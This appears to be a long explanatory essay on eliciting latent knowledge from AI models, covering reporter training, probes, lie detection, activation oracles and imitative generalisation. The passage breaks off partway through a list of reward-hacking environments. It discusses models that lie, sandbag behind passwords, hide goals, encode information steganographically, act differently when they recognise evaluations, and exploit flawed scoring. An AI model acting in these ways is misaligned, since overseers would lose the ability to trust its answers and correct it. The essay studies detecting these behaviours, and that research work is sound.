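One popular idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, not just with the predicted video. An honest reporter, unlike a human simulator, can give different answers about two worlds with the same video.

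But a reporter can vary its answers without making them more accurate. If a person who saw the video would give the diamond a 50% chance of being safe, the reporter can use the predictor's internal numbers as a source of randomness and answer "yes" half the time. Its answers now differ between worlds with identical videos, but they are unrelated to where the diamond is.

A better version rewards answers that help a second AI with a task such as guessing the predictor's activations. Random answers would be hard to use for this. But the reporter could hide information in its wording, a technique called steganography. If it has eight ways of saying that the diamond is safe, its choice among them can convey three bits of information unrelated to the diamond. Developers can allow only "yes" or "no", but the reporter can then encode information in its answers to questions that people can't settle,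 such as questions about what is happening on the far side of the moon. Excluding irrelevant questions doesn't solve the problem, because people also can't settle some relevant ones, such as whether someone tampered with the camera.

Sam Marks proposed requiring answers to change gradually when the world changes gradually. Suppose a thief makes ten attempts to put a false screen in front of the camera. The first takes one second, and each later attempt takes half as long as the one before, until on the tenth the screen goes up between two frames. An honest reporter answers similarly about the ninth and tenth attempts, but a human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". The difficulty is measuring how much the world has changed. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, adding the word "not" barely changes its state but greatly changes the world it describes.

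Other entrants proposed training a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors. The reporter for a simple predictor might be honest, and each later one would need only a small update. The centre noted that many machine-learning researchers hold a similar view, that a system honest early in training will stay honest. Its counterexample is a predictor that learns a new way of modelling the world but at first gives it little weight. Translating the new model takes many extra bits at once, so training may instead add a human simulator for that part only. The reporter would then be honest about some things and not others, depending on how the predictor represents them.

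Some of the prizewinning proposals fail only under an extra pessimistic assumption, so they could still work on real models. In 2021 Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that some solution works in every case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

### Christiano's model with two heads

Before the SmartVault work, Christiano designed a scheme to address his own bit-counting argument. In that argument, specifying the world model takes *N* bits (a trillion), pointing to a labeller's answers takes 1,000 bits, and translating honestly takes 10,000.

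Christiano's idea was to specify language first and use it to work out part of the model of humans, so that language would not have to be specified twice. The model has two outputs, or heads, which share one world model. One head answers honestly and the other predicts what a human would say. The first stage of learning fixes both heads and half of the world model, leaving out everything about how people answer questions. The second stage fills in the rest, requiring the two heads to agree on a training set with correct labels.

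first stage: *N*/2 + 10,000 + 1,000

second stage: *N*/2 − 10,000

total: *N* + 1,000

The second stage saves bits by requiring the heads to agree. If a learner filled in its model of the humans at random, only about one version in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ would use language correctly on a rich enough set of questions, and all the others would make the heads disagree. Requiring agreement eliminates those versions, so the learner doesn't need 10,000 bits to pick out a correct one. This saving offsets the bits used to specify the translation, so the total is the same as for an ordinary human simulator.

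The scheme can't do better than this tie. A learner can always force agreement by copying the honest head's rules into the part of the world model that produces human answers. This takes about 10,000 bits, so agreement can never save more than that. At this point nothing prevents the two heads from becoming identical, a possibility one reader raised. Two copies of the simulator take 1,000 bits and agree automatically, and their total is also *N* + 1,000.

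Christiano added a second, larger data set to break the tie. It includes some questions that an ordinary labeller gets wrong but a more careful process, with more evidence and AI help, gets right. The first head must match this larger set, but the two heads still need to agree only on the smaller one. Suppose simulating the careful process takes 2,000 bits.

| First head | Second head | Bits for heads | Bits saved | Total |
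|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Simulates ordinary labeller | 11,000 | 10,000 | *N* + 1,000 |
| Simulates careful process | Simulates careful process | 2,000 | 0 | *N* + 2,000 |
| Simulates careful process | Honest | 12,000 | 10,000 | *N* + 2,000 |
| Honest | Honest | 10,000 | 0 | *N* + 10,000 |

The honest model now comes out ahead by 1,000 bits in a trillion. Another possible pair has a first head that simulates the careful process and a second that simulates the ordinary labeller. This pair comes out behind only if the agreement between its heads saves fewer than 1,000 bits. Christiano called his assumptions somewhat heroic, and small changes to them reverse the result. Another reader thought the agreement should save 9,000 bits, which would make the total *N* + 2,000 and leave the simulator ahead in the first comparison. Christiano defended 10,000, arguing that the number of bits needed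 to look up a human's answer does not affect how rarely random humans answer correctly. His reply seems right, but the calculation also assumes that random humans and random translations are equally likely to use words correctly, which nobody has shown.

*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a follow-up to work done with Christiano, describes more serious problems. The learner has to specify which parameters belong to which stage, and this may take many bits. A dishonest model could also use the second stage for another purpose, for example to require that the world model predict the second half of each training input from the first. That condition would determine most of the world model, probably including how people talk, so requiring the heads to agree would save few additional bits.

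The follow-up tries to prevent this by requiring agreement on all possible inputs except those the human couldn't understand. A learner can then satisfy the condition by filling in a human who understands nothing. The post calls this the "rocks for brains" problem and describes it as basically fatal. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano wrote of his scheme, "I don't think I succeeded", though he remained fairly optimistic that some approach would.

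### A dictionary that makes the labels true

A reporter that translates from the predictor's internals could still give words the wrong meanings. One critic of the SmartVault proposals argues this from mathematical logic, where an interpretation assigns a meaning to each word of a language. Training on human labels searches for an interpretation of the predictor's internals that makes the labellers' sentences true, and there may be many. If diamonds and eggs always appeared together in D, the word "diamond" could refer to the predictor's representation of eggs.

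Speakers of either language can object to a bad translation between two human languages, but here only the labeller can object. More labels or a preference for short dictionaries would expose most accidental pairings. But a reporter could also construct its dictionary by predicting what the labeller would say and finding an interpretation that makes it true. This is possible in principle, because Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees such an interpretation for any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard formal language of mathematics.

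A reporter like this is a human simulator with an extra step, so training is unlikely to favor it over the plain version. The objection matters more for testing reporters. Developers who confirm that a reporter computes its answers from the predictor's internals still don't know whether its words refer to the right things. The critic proposes training the reporter on the work of experts who study what individual parts of a network do and follow each concept from the point in training where it first appears. Such a reporter would copy the experts' systematic mistakes, but those mistakes would at least be about the network.

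### Probes and the search for truth without labels

Researchers were already using probes to look for knowledge inside networks. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. To build a truth probe, a researcher runs a model on statements known to be true or false, records its activations and fits a formula, usually a weighted sum, that separates the two groups. The result is ambiguous, as with any other learner, because the labels fit both "true" and "people believe it".

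Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid this by using no labels at all. They turned each question into a pair of statements, one answering "yes" and the other "no". A probe gave them probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, and training minimised

L = ( *p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻) )² + min( *p*⁺, *p*⁻ )²

The first term is small if the probabilities of a statement and its opposite add up to one, as they should. The second is small if the probe is confident. The method did slightly better than asking the models directly, and it kept working when the prompt encouraged wrong answers.

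But a probe can also reach zero loss by detecting a property other than truth, as long as exactly one of two opposite statements has that property. For example, if labellers always accept exactly one of the two, the probe could detect "a labeller would accept this statement". *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the loss. It also showed that when the text included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probe often detected her opinion instead of the right answer. Training a probe without human labels therefore doesn't prevent it from detecting human opinions that the model represents.

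To test probes properly, researchers needed models that gave wrong answers despite having the information to answer correctly. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes 12 data sets and a group of models fine-tuned to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes on the middle layers could usually recover the right answer even when the model gave the wrong one.

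The measure was AUROC, the chance that a classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen true statement than to a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between prompts where the model was truthful and prompts where it wasn't. On questions harder than those used to train the probe, it recovered 75%. This second test is closer to how the naive strategy would be used, because the questions of interest there are the hard ones. But the researchers still knew the answers to all the questions, and errors tied to one name may be much easier to separate from knowledge than errors that run through most human writing.

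*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test closer to the SmartVault. Each example in its four data sets had a text and several measurements of whether some outcome had occurred. In part of the data, tampering could make all the measurements positive. A detector had to separate these cases from real successes and could train on a trusted subset without tampering. The best methods beat simple baselines on most of the data sets but remained well short of perfect. The test is useful because the measurements are wrong in exactly the cases the detector must catch. But the researchers had to know which cases involved tampering in order to score the detectors.

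### Training models to be honest

*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, Anthropic, November 2025) compared probes with simpler methods in five settings where Claude models made false statements. One model followed instructions written in a simple cipher and denied that it had received any. Another solved mathematics problems badly unless the prompt contained a password. A third had a hidden goal of getting high scores from the program that graded it. In the other two settings, the publicly released Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave false answers under pressure, for instance when the user seemed to want the information to cause harm.

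The researchers didn't allow any method to train on labelled examples from these settings. Their most successful training data didn't involve ciphers or passwords. In one example, a prompt instructs the model to advise drivers and play down serious faults. When the user asks whether it has any deceptive instructions, the model admits that it does.

| Method | Average honesty |
|---|---|
| None | 27% |
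| Honesty fine-tuning | 52% |
| Honesty fine-tuning and a prompt asking for honesty | 65% |

Fine-tuning on unrelated material had much less effect, so the improvement didn't come only from models forgetting their training to lie. The best method reached about 80% or more in three settings, but the model with the hidden goal remained difficult. Honesty fine-tuning reached 36% on that model, compared with 10% for prompting.

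More elaborate methods did worse, including truth probes and steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's activations. However, on the multiple-choice questions with a harmful user, a single probe using a "correct answer" feature inside a smaller Claude model detected every lie, though that feature was specific to such questions.

Showing a model its own transcript and asking whether it contained falsehoods detected lies with an average AUROC of 0.82. With an honesty-trained version of the model, the average rose to 0.88. Models that had learned to lie about something often still identified the lie when it appeared in another context. Wang and colleagues take this as some evidence that consistent deception may not arise easily, but they didn't try hard to build a model that lies consistently.

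These results show that general training in honesty can carry over to topics it didn't cover, which the naive strategy requires. They don't show that this happens on questions humans can't answer, because the researchers could read the cipher and check the mathematics, and they used that knowledge to score the methods.

They also needed evidence that a false answer was a lie and not ignorance. In several settings, they removed the pressure and checked whether the model then answered correctly. This check would not detect a human simulator, because it gives the answer that people believe whether or not anyone pressures it, and so would look like a model that doesn't know.

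### Whether written reasoning reveals what drives an answer

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. If the reasoning showed everything that influenced the answer, a developer could read it and wouldn't need a reporter.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note attributing one of the answers to a Stanford professor. When the hint made the models switch to the suggested answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time.

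But a model can easily use a hint without writing anything down. Its written reasoning should reveal more when a task is too long to do without writing out the steps. In the SmartVault, reading the reasoning would help reveal a plan that the AI has to work out in words, but would help less with a fact that the predictor infers in a single pass.

In three of their lie-detection tests, Wang and colleagues turned on reasoning and gave the reasoning text to the model judging the answers. AUROC rose from 0.95 to 0.96 in one setting, from 0.80 to 0.84 in another and from 0.64 to 0.66 in the third. So the reasoning contained some extra evidence of lying, but not much.

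Both experiments relied on researchers knowing about the hint or the lie, which the reasoning might leave out. On a question in D′, a reader who sees a sensible argument that doesn't mention a hint can't tell whether the model had one.

### Models trained to describe activations

A probe answers one fixed question. Researchers have recently trained language models to answer any question about another model's activations, which comes much closer to the reporter in the SmartVault. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made a copy of the model they wanted to study, inserted activations from the original into the copy, and trained the copy to answer questions about them. If *v* is an activation from the original and *h* is the copy's own activation at a placeholder in the prompt, the copy continues with

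*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v* / ‖*v*‖

Dividing by the length of *v* and multiplying by the length of *h* gives every inserted activation a suitable size, wherever it came from.

The oracle was trained on about a million examples. In some, it answered questions about hidden instructions ("What is the assistant's tone?"). In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, and in the rest it predicted the words before or after the activations. Researchers knew the correct answers to all of these. Training an activation oracle therefore applies the naive strategy to a network's internals, using questions about activations that people can answer.

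The oracle generalised surprisingly well to fine-tuned models, although it had not been trained on activations from any. In one test, a model had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, even though the word wasn't in the text, compared with 4% for the best earlier method for reading internals. It also identified hidden instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52%. Adding more varied training tasks usually improved the results. On one of the three kinds of secret, though, getting the model to continue a text that began "The secret is" worked better, without looking inside the model.

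Later work has found several weaknesses in activation oracles. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, report that oracles invent things and give vague answers. Their four changes to the training made oracles considerably more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) cites an earlier observation that oracles often answer even when their confidence is low, and finds that the confidence an oracle expresses in words can be a poor guide to whether it is right. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) finds that oracles given further fine-tuning can fail to report specific concepts that are present in the activations, and calls these failures blind spots.

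Bauer and colleagues also warn about text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the text that the original model was reading and answers from that. This may be the weakness that matters most for the naive strategy, because it closely resembles human simulation. An oracle attached to the SmartVault's predictor could reconstruct the video and describe what it appears to show, and it would be right whenever what the video appeared to show was true. The secret-word test rules this out because the word isn't in the text, but a test using ordinary documents might not.

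Researchers are now asking oracles about things a model may never put into words. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a test of whether a model believes it is in an evaluation or in real use. This belief could matter a great deal to a developer, since a model that recognises tests may behave differently outside them. The researchers take activations from three depths in the network, ask the oracle the question with the two options in both orders, in case it favours whichever comes last, and average the results.

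A newer method doesn't need questions with known answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a system to describe activations in ordinary language without human descriptions to copy. The system, an autoencoder, converts an activation into text and then tries to rebuild the activation from that text. A description counts as good if it contains enough information to rebuild the activation. In a test where AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model, agents with these descriptions did better than agents using other methods, even without access to the model's training data.

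Some evidence also suggests that the descriptions capture what drives a model's output. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, reports that when researchers edited descriptions, the model's output changed accordingly in specific examples. It also notes that descriptions can include false claims and vary with the layer of the network they come from, so a finding needs independent support. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the findings of their case studies by other methods.

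The design closely resembles the 2022 prize proposal that rewarded a reporter for helping a second AI guess the predictor's activations. It avoids the most direct reason for a reporter to imitate labellers, because there are no labels. But the counterexample to that proposal also applies here. Training rewards text that allows accurate reconstruction, and the wording of a text can encode the necessary information even when its statements are false. Researchers can measure how often this happens only where they have another way to find out what the activation represents, as they did with the misaligned model, because they had introduced the problem themselves.

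## How imitative generalisation lets human judgement choose the rule

Most attempts to get honest answers still rely on a network to generalise from D to D′. In *Learning the prior* (2020), Christiano proposed giving that step to people, an idea that later became known as imitative generalisation. A developer would search the data for background knowledge that helps people predict the labels in D, have people apply that knowledge to D′, and use networks only to imitate those people on a larger scale. Barnes, who worked on the idea with him at OpenAI, thinks it has too many open questions to count as an algorithm yet.

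### From one forecaster to billions of examples

Christiano's example is forecasting. D contains questions from the last few years, whose outcomes anyone can look up, and D′ contains questions about the coming years that matter for planning. Under the naive strategy, the network's prior would determine which lessons of the past apply to the future.

Christiano starts with a case where D and D′ are both small. The developer can hire someone to read all of D, learn from it, and forecast the answer to every question in D′, without any machine learning. The forecaster uses their own sense of what is plausible to decide which patterns to trust.

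Suppose D is still short enough to read but D′ has 100,000 questions. The developer picks 5,000 of them at random, pays people who have studied D to forecast the answers, trains a network to predict those forecasts, and uses it for the other 95,000. One reader asked whether the same problem recurs, since the network that predicts the forecasts also has a strange prior. Christiano replied that the developer can draw as many i.i.d. questions from D′ as they like, and that networks do fine in that setting. The developer can also hold back some of the 5,000 forecasts to measure how well the network predicts them. People have already done the hard part by generalising from the past to the future, so the network only has to generalise within D′.

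The full proposal is for cases where D is also too large for anyone to read, perhaps billions of examples. People then need a digest of what can be learned from D, which Christiano calls Z. He first imagines Z as a few pages of background text that might contain models for extrapolating trends, a few assumptions about how the world works, and estimates of important quantities.

### The score for a background text

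The developer looks for the Z that maximises

log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(*y* | *x*, Z)

where the sum covers every question *x* in D and its label *y*. Prior(Z) is the probability that people would give to the text before seeing D. P(*y* | *x*, Z) is the probability that a person would give to the label *y* if they took everything in Z as true.

This is the Bayesian score for a rule, with human judgement supplying both terms. By Bayes' rule, the text with the highest total is the one people would find most probable if they could update on all of D. They don't have to do that update themselves, because each judgement is about only one text, or one example in the light of one text, and the computer adds the judgements up.

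*Notes on Learning the Prior*, an essay that works through the proposal in detail, points out that this selects a single best text, although Christiano has said he wants a full posterior, in which every hypothesis keeps its probability. The difference matters when competing hypotheses are similarly likely. If, given D, one account of the housing market had a 60% chance of being right and another had 40%, people who received only the first would forecast as if it were certain. Barnes's version avoids this by letting Z describe a distribution over hypotheses, so the text could include both accounts and their probabilities.

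### Four steps to labels on D′

A search might try a huge number of texts against billions of examples, and people can't supply that many judgements. Networks therefore learn to imitate them. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* divides the procedure into four steps:

1. People judge how plausible various candidate texts are, and one network learns to predict these judgements. People also judge how plausible an answer to a question in D is if a given text is true, and a second network learns to predict those.
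2. A search uses the two networks to look for the text with the highest total score.
3. As the search moves on to new kinds of text, people judge some of those too, and the developer retrains both networks.
4. People receive the best text, Z\*, and use it to judge answers to a random sample of questions from D′. A third network learns to predict these judgements and then labels the rest of D′.

The third step collects fresh human judgements, which keep the networks working on the kind of text they were trained on. Without it, the search would eventually reach texts unlike any that people had judged. The networks' predictions of human opinion could be badly wrong for those texts, and the search would favour the ones that the networks overrated. The same selection effect fills a list of approved plans with bad ones.

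People can't be expected to estimate the log probability of a text, so Barnes suggests asking them which of two texts is more plausible and fitting a score to their choices, much as developers do with ratings of chatbot answers. This is reasonable because the search only needs differences between scores. But it is easier to learn from comparisons which text is more plausible than by how much. Someone who finds one text clearly more plausible will choose it every time, whether the difference is 10 bits or 50, and the size of that difference determines how much evidence from D is needed to outweigh it.

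Another reader asked what would stop the imitating networks from learning facts about D themselves, which would make Z unnecessary. Christiano answered that the networks are trained only to match people's judgements, not to predict D, so a fact about the data can raise the score only if it is in Z, where people use it.

The stock-buying example shows what the procedure could achieve if it worked. D might contain thousands of past companies and whether each announced a merger, with no labels about private talks. The best Z might be that mergers usually follow months of secret talks, which leave traces in executives' travel and lawyers' workloads. A person who had read this could judge from two companies' current records whether their executives were probably talking, which is a question in D′.

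### Huskies under a human prior

With the network's prior, the white-pixel rule started 10 bits ahead of the wolf rule, and no number of huskies on snow could change that. Suppose that people would give "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" a description length of 15 bits, and "a husky is any photograph with a lot of white in the bottom half" one of 40. Each rule still loses 14.5 bits on a thousand huskies on snow:

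| Whose prior | White-pixel rule (bits) | Wolf rule (bits) | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's | −34.5 | −44.5 | 1,024 to 1 for white pixels |
| People's | −54.5 | −29.5 | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) to 1 for the wolf rule |

The search would therefore choose the text about wolf-like dogs without needing any photograph of a husky on grass. When a labeller sees a husky on grass in D′, with that text beside it, they will call it a husky with about 99% probability. The learner that weighed both rules under the network's prior gave that label a probability of about 1%.

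A lead of 25 bits is large but can be overcome. Four greyhounds on snow mislabelled as huskies would cancel it, at 6.6 bits each. This helps when people's first impressions are wrong, because a little clear evidence can correct them. It also means that a human prior settles cases where the labels are ambiguous, but gives only limited protection when they are misleading.

Nobody would use this method to classify dog breeds. As Barnes says, a developer would give the labellers a breed guide, or let them look through D and take notes. The method is for cases where no guide exists and the pattern is too complicated for people to work out from a few examples.

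### What happens to the naive strategy's failures

When many rules fit D equally well, imitative generalisation uses the human prior to choose between them, so the choice no longer depends on which rule gradient descent happens to find.

Imitative generalisation still produces a human simulator, but this time intentionally: the final network predicts what a person who has Z\* would say. In the SmartVault, if Z\* includes the fact that repeatedly reading one location in the computer's memory can corrupt the camera, a labeller who sees the diamond in the video will still say that it is probably gone, and so will a network that imitates the labeller. The network does not need to favour the truth over human opinion, provided that Z\* contains what the predictor has learned.

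Predictable mistakes in D can still cause some problems. If the people who counted chairs often missed those behind tables, the best-scoring Z might include a note that the recorded numbers leave out hidden chairs. But people would read that in Z and could allow for it on D′, whereas a network trained directly on the labels would learn to leave out hidden chairs. The proposal does not correct mistakes that people make while using Z\*, because the third network learns those too.

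Barnes wanted the method mainly to improve people's judgement of plans. An overseer with Z\* would approve fewer bad plans, but the search through plans would still favour those that exploited the remaining gaps in the overseer's knowledge.

A simpler scheme trains a network to make predictions and explain them, and penalises explanations that sound suspicious. When a reader asked how imitative generalisation differs from this, Barnes replied that nothing in the simpler scheme ties the explanation to the reasoning behind the prediction, so the network could predict in one way and give a reassuring explanation that describes another. In imitative generalisation, people use Z to make the predictions, so a reassuring explanation that didn't help them predict would get a low score.

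### Whether text can hold what a network knows

All this assumes that a good Z exists and that a search can find it. In a podcast interview quoted in *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Barnes said they had the right sort of direction and some completely impractical versions, but nothing in mind that seemed likely to work.

A lot of knowledge is hard to put into text, the obvious form for Z. People learn to recognise a dog breed much more easily from pictures than from a description, and labellers who look for features on a written list may do worse than a network that has learned to recognise dogs without words. The developer could add diagrams for dogs, but it is less clear what would help a person follow instructions about protein folding, where human eyesight and common sense are little use. Barnes compares this to a blind person labelling photographs. For that person, a purely written Z would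 have to explain how to calculate where the edges are from individual pixels, then how to identify ears and tails from the edges. It would be extremely long, and hardly anyone could use it.

Searching over text is also hard, because gradient descent makes slight changes to parameters and a word can't be changed slightly. Barnes suggested that people could propose descriptions and a model could learn to imitate them. Since then, language models have made this kind of search practical for short texts. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe a method in which a language model reads about another model's attempts and then rewrites that model's instructions. They argue that a model can often learn much more from language than from the single number that reinforcement learning provides, and that their method can outperform reinforcement learning.

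Other results are mixed. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) cites studies in which the better method depended on the task. In *Reflection in the Dark*, Liu, Xia and colleagues started GEPA from a defective prompt on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and its revisions reduced accuracy from 23.81% to 13.50%. So Barnes's worry about the search has partly eased. But a prompt is a page or so of instructions for a model already trained on the subject, while Z would have to contain that knowledge itself.

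### A network with notes attached

Barnes instead proposes making Z a neural network together with notes on what its parts do. One note might be that neuron 327 detects dogs' ears, and another that the final neuron indicates a husky. The search adjusts the network's parameters and the notes together, perhaps starting from a network already trained on D. A person who trusts the notes can label a photograph by running the network and checking which parts are active. The blind labeller could use detectors for floppy ears and fluffy coats without knowing how they work.

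The notes have to be true, and the labels in D can't ensure that. If the neuron marked "husky" really detects snow, people who rely on it will still predict every label in D correctly, so only the prior can rule out the false note. Barnes hopes people would look at the wiring, notice that the "husky" neuron responds strongly to a snow detector and not at all to ears, tail or coat, and reject the combination as implausible.

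That works only if the notes on the other parts are accurate. If the snow detector carried the note "fluffy coat", the wiring would look sensible. People would then have to examine how the supposed coat detector works, then how its parts work, down towards the pixels, and they may reach a part whose function no human word describes. If they give up and trust the output, the network's prior determines how huskies on grass are classified, just as it does under the naive strategy.

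Barnes compares this version to Microscope AI, a proposal associated with the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. In Microscope AI, developers train a network, study what it has learned, and use the insights themselves without deploying the network. Imitative generalisation would search directly for an understandable object, whereas Microscope AI extracts one from a finished network. Both need such an object to exist, and image recognition provides some evidence that it can. OpenAI built a collection of visualisations of the neurons in several vision networks, and according to Barnes, the team learned a lot about how to tell dog breeds apart by exploring the collection.

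### When Z is too large to read

A Z that matched everything a powerful network had learned would be far too long for one person to read. Christiano suggests using debate or amplification to work with it. In debate, two AI systems could argue over what to predict about a question, assuming everything in Z is true. Each would cite short passages, and the human judge would need to read only those. In amplification, the person would split the question into smaller ones and give them to AI assistants, which would look up the relevant parts of Z.

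Barnes argued that people would still need Z even if these methods work, because some answers depend on patterns spread across the whole data set. If people applied the methods directly to D, a debate about one of these answers would have to go through the entire training set, possibly at many points in the argument, and that would take far too much computation. Z stores the result of reading the data, so the reading only has to be done once.

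Christiano at first thought Z might be much longer than the network itself, perhaps trillions of words. Nobody could store or optimise such a text directly, so another network would produce any word of it on request. He doubted that plain text would work even then, and preferred a tree-like structure in which each complex object unfolds into slightly simpler ones until a person can read the pieces. One reader objected that the networks helping people to use such a Z would be trained on D and then used on D′, which is the kind of generalisation the method is meant to avoid. Christiano said that developers could train them on both sets, or use separate networks.

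About a year later, he had largely moved away from this view. A trained network's parameters are already a compressed version of what it learned from D, and Z only has to perform as well as they do, so he expected Z to be about the same size. He also thought Z would have to reflect the network's structure. He wrote that finding a form of Z that people could reason with seemed really hard, and that it might in some sense just restate the original problem.

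In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano added that Z will sometimes need neural networks to translate between the model's thinking and human language, and that this brings back many of the naive strategy's difficulties. A translating network would learn from passages whose meaning people can check, and on the rest it could act as either an honest reporter or a human simulator.

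A different argument, from the builder-breaker game, leads to the same point. The builder hopes that Z will extend people's picture of the world, for example by adding facts about transistors, while words like "diamond" keep their meaning. The breaker replies that the most predictive picture may not contain anything that corresponds to a diamond. People could then use it to predict the next frame of the video and still be unable to say where the diamond is. In the example of the two companies, the best predictor of mergers might be a statistical pattern that doesn't represent conversations between executives. A person who had it could forecast the announcement without learning about any talks.

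Understanding an existing model of the world may be far quicker than discovering a good one. Suppose that aliens were simulating our universe and gave us the code. Discovering the rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years, but with the code, and the ability to watch ourselves walk around in the output, we might work out which parts correspond to people and chairs in a few years. The right correspondence might be obvious once we found it. But nobody can yet describe a procedure for recognising it that would work on any model, and without one, a search for the correspondence could produce a human simulator again.

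### The probability of a whole library

The first term of the score is hard to estimate because people are poor at assigning probabilities even to simple claims, and here they would have to judge an enormous number of claims together. Barnes answers that no better prior is available than the considered judgement of people with AI help, and that these people could adopt a network's prior on some subject if they thought it was better. They would also only have to judge whether a change made the text more or less plausible, rather than calculate a probability.

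Geoffrey Irving, Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger examined the problem in *Learning the smooth prior* (April 2022), which *Notes on Learning the Prior* explains. They suppose that people learn what is in Z through a model that produces statements from it. Prior(Z) then most directly means the probability that all these statements are true, so a single false one reduces it to zero.

Even if no statement is false, the result depends heavily on how the statements are related. For example, 1,000 independent statements that each have a 99% chance of being true have a 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%, chance of all being true, which gives Z a penalty of 14.5 bits. If the statements all restate the same claim, the chance is still 99%, and the penalty is about 0.01 bits. The difference is larger than the 10 bits that separated the husky rules under the network's prior.

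People judge a book without working out how all its claims are related. Irving thinks they use arguments that each involve only a few statements, because people can't hold more in mind. This would be enough if every statement depended on only a few others. His counterexample is a chain of statements that starts with "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf" and changes slightly at each step, first to a "big" dog, then to one "closely related to wolves", until it becomes a statement that ripe tomatoes are red. Each statement is almost the same as the next, but the first and last are unrelated, and no boundary marks where the dependence ends. An earlier experiment with a language model had produced similar chains of sentences, though they sometimes flipped from a claim to its opposite on the way.

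Irving then considers a weaker hope, that people could work out the probability of the whole from the probabilities of all small groups of statements. A four-sided die is enough to show that this can't be true in general:

| Three claims about the roll | Each claim | Any two together | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1 or 2", "1 or 3", "1 or 4" | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| "1 or 2", "1 or 3", "2 or 3" | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |

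Checking every claim and every pair would give the same numbers in both rows, even though the three claims in the second row can't all be true. In a debate about how plausible Z is, a dishonest debater could use the pairs to defend an impossible text. Similar examples exist for larger groups, so checking triples or groups of ten wouldn't fully solve the problem either.

The die is an artificial case, and real knowledge may rarely be arranged like this. Irving and Shah wanted to find out when the assumption fails, so that developers could leave a safety margin or be confident that every misleading argument has a simple rebuttal. Irving still expected Z would probably have to be something like the network's weights. Responding to the essay, he wrote that some of what a model knows is statistical, and that he couldn't see how to convey it to people without a simplifying assumption. Safety would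 then depend on that assumption introducing little error, or on solving the problem of eliciting latent knowledge in a way that let developers restrict an AI to acting on what people can interpret.

### One bad answer in 100,000

Suppose that someone solves all of this, and the third network has an excellent Z\* behind it and a random sample of D′ to learn from. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Christiano's post, described how it could still fail. Say that the network trains on *N* human answers and then answers 10*N* questions from the same pool. It can't tell training from use, but it could give a catastrophic answer at random with a probability of 1 in 10*N*. The chance that this never happens in training is

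(1 − 1/(10*N*))^*N* ≈ *e*^(−0.1) ≈ 90%

and the chance that it happens at least once in use is 1 − *e*^(−1), or about 63%. So the network has about a 57% chance of passing training without a catastrophe and then causing one.

Ordinary testing wouldn't help much, because a random sample is good for measuring average quality, and a network with excellent average quality can still fail disastrously on rare occasions. If a developer checks 10,000 random answers and finds no catastrophe, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 at the 95% confidence level, which would mean about 30 catastrophes over 100,000 questions.

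Christiano agreed that the method only limits the average, but he considered this progress because the naive strategy doesn't give developers even that. Developers can address rare failures with techniques such as adversarial training, in which they search for inputs that make a model behave badly and train it on them. But these techniques require people to recognise a bad answer, and on D′ people without Z\* often can't. He hoped to reduce the problem to one of robustness, which other methods might solve. That seems a fair description of what the proposal offers. Its usefulness depends on how much harm one failure can do, so it is very useful for a forecasting service and much less useful for a system that could do irreversible harm with a single answer.

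The guarantee on the average also has limits in practice. Real questions arrive over time rather than from a fixed pool, so a network could learn to recognise the date or detect that nobody is correcting it any more. Shah pointed out that although training rewards the network for generalising as people do, it might still pursue power and give human-like answers only as a means to get it.

### Prompts that describe the exploit

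Nobody seems to have tested the whole proposal. The closest experiment is in Biddulph and Carroll's *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (2026). They asked whether training that has to store what it learns in readable text would reveal reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its scoring instead of doing the task.

They used GEPA to train a model by changing only its instructions. The model attempts many examples, and a program scores the attempts. A second language model reads the scored attempts and rewrites the instructions to improve them. GEPA repeats this process and keeps the instructions that score best. For comparison, they also trained models on the same tasks with ordinary reinforcement learning, which changes the parameters.

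Each of the three environments had a deliberate flaw in its scoring:

- In a multiple-choice test, half the questions came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the model scored by following the hint.
- In conversations with simulated users who had delusional or speculative ideas, the model scored by agreeing with users who had followed AI advice uncritically in the past, but not with sceptical ones.
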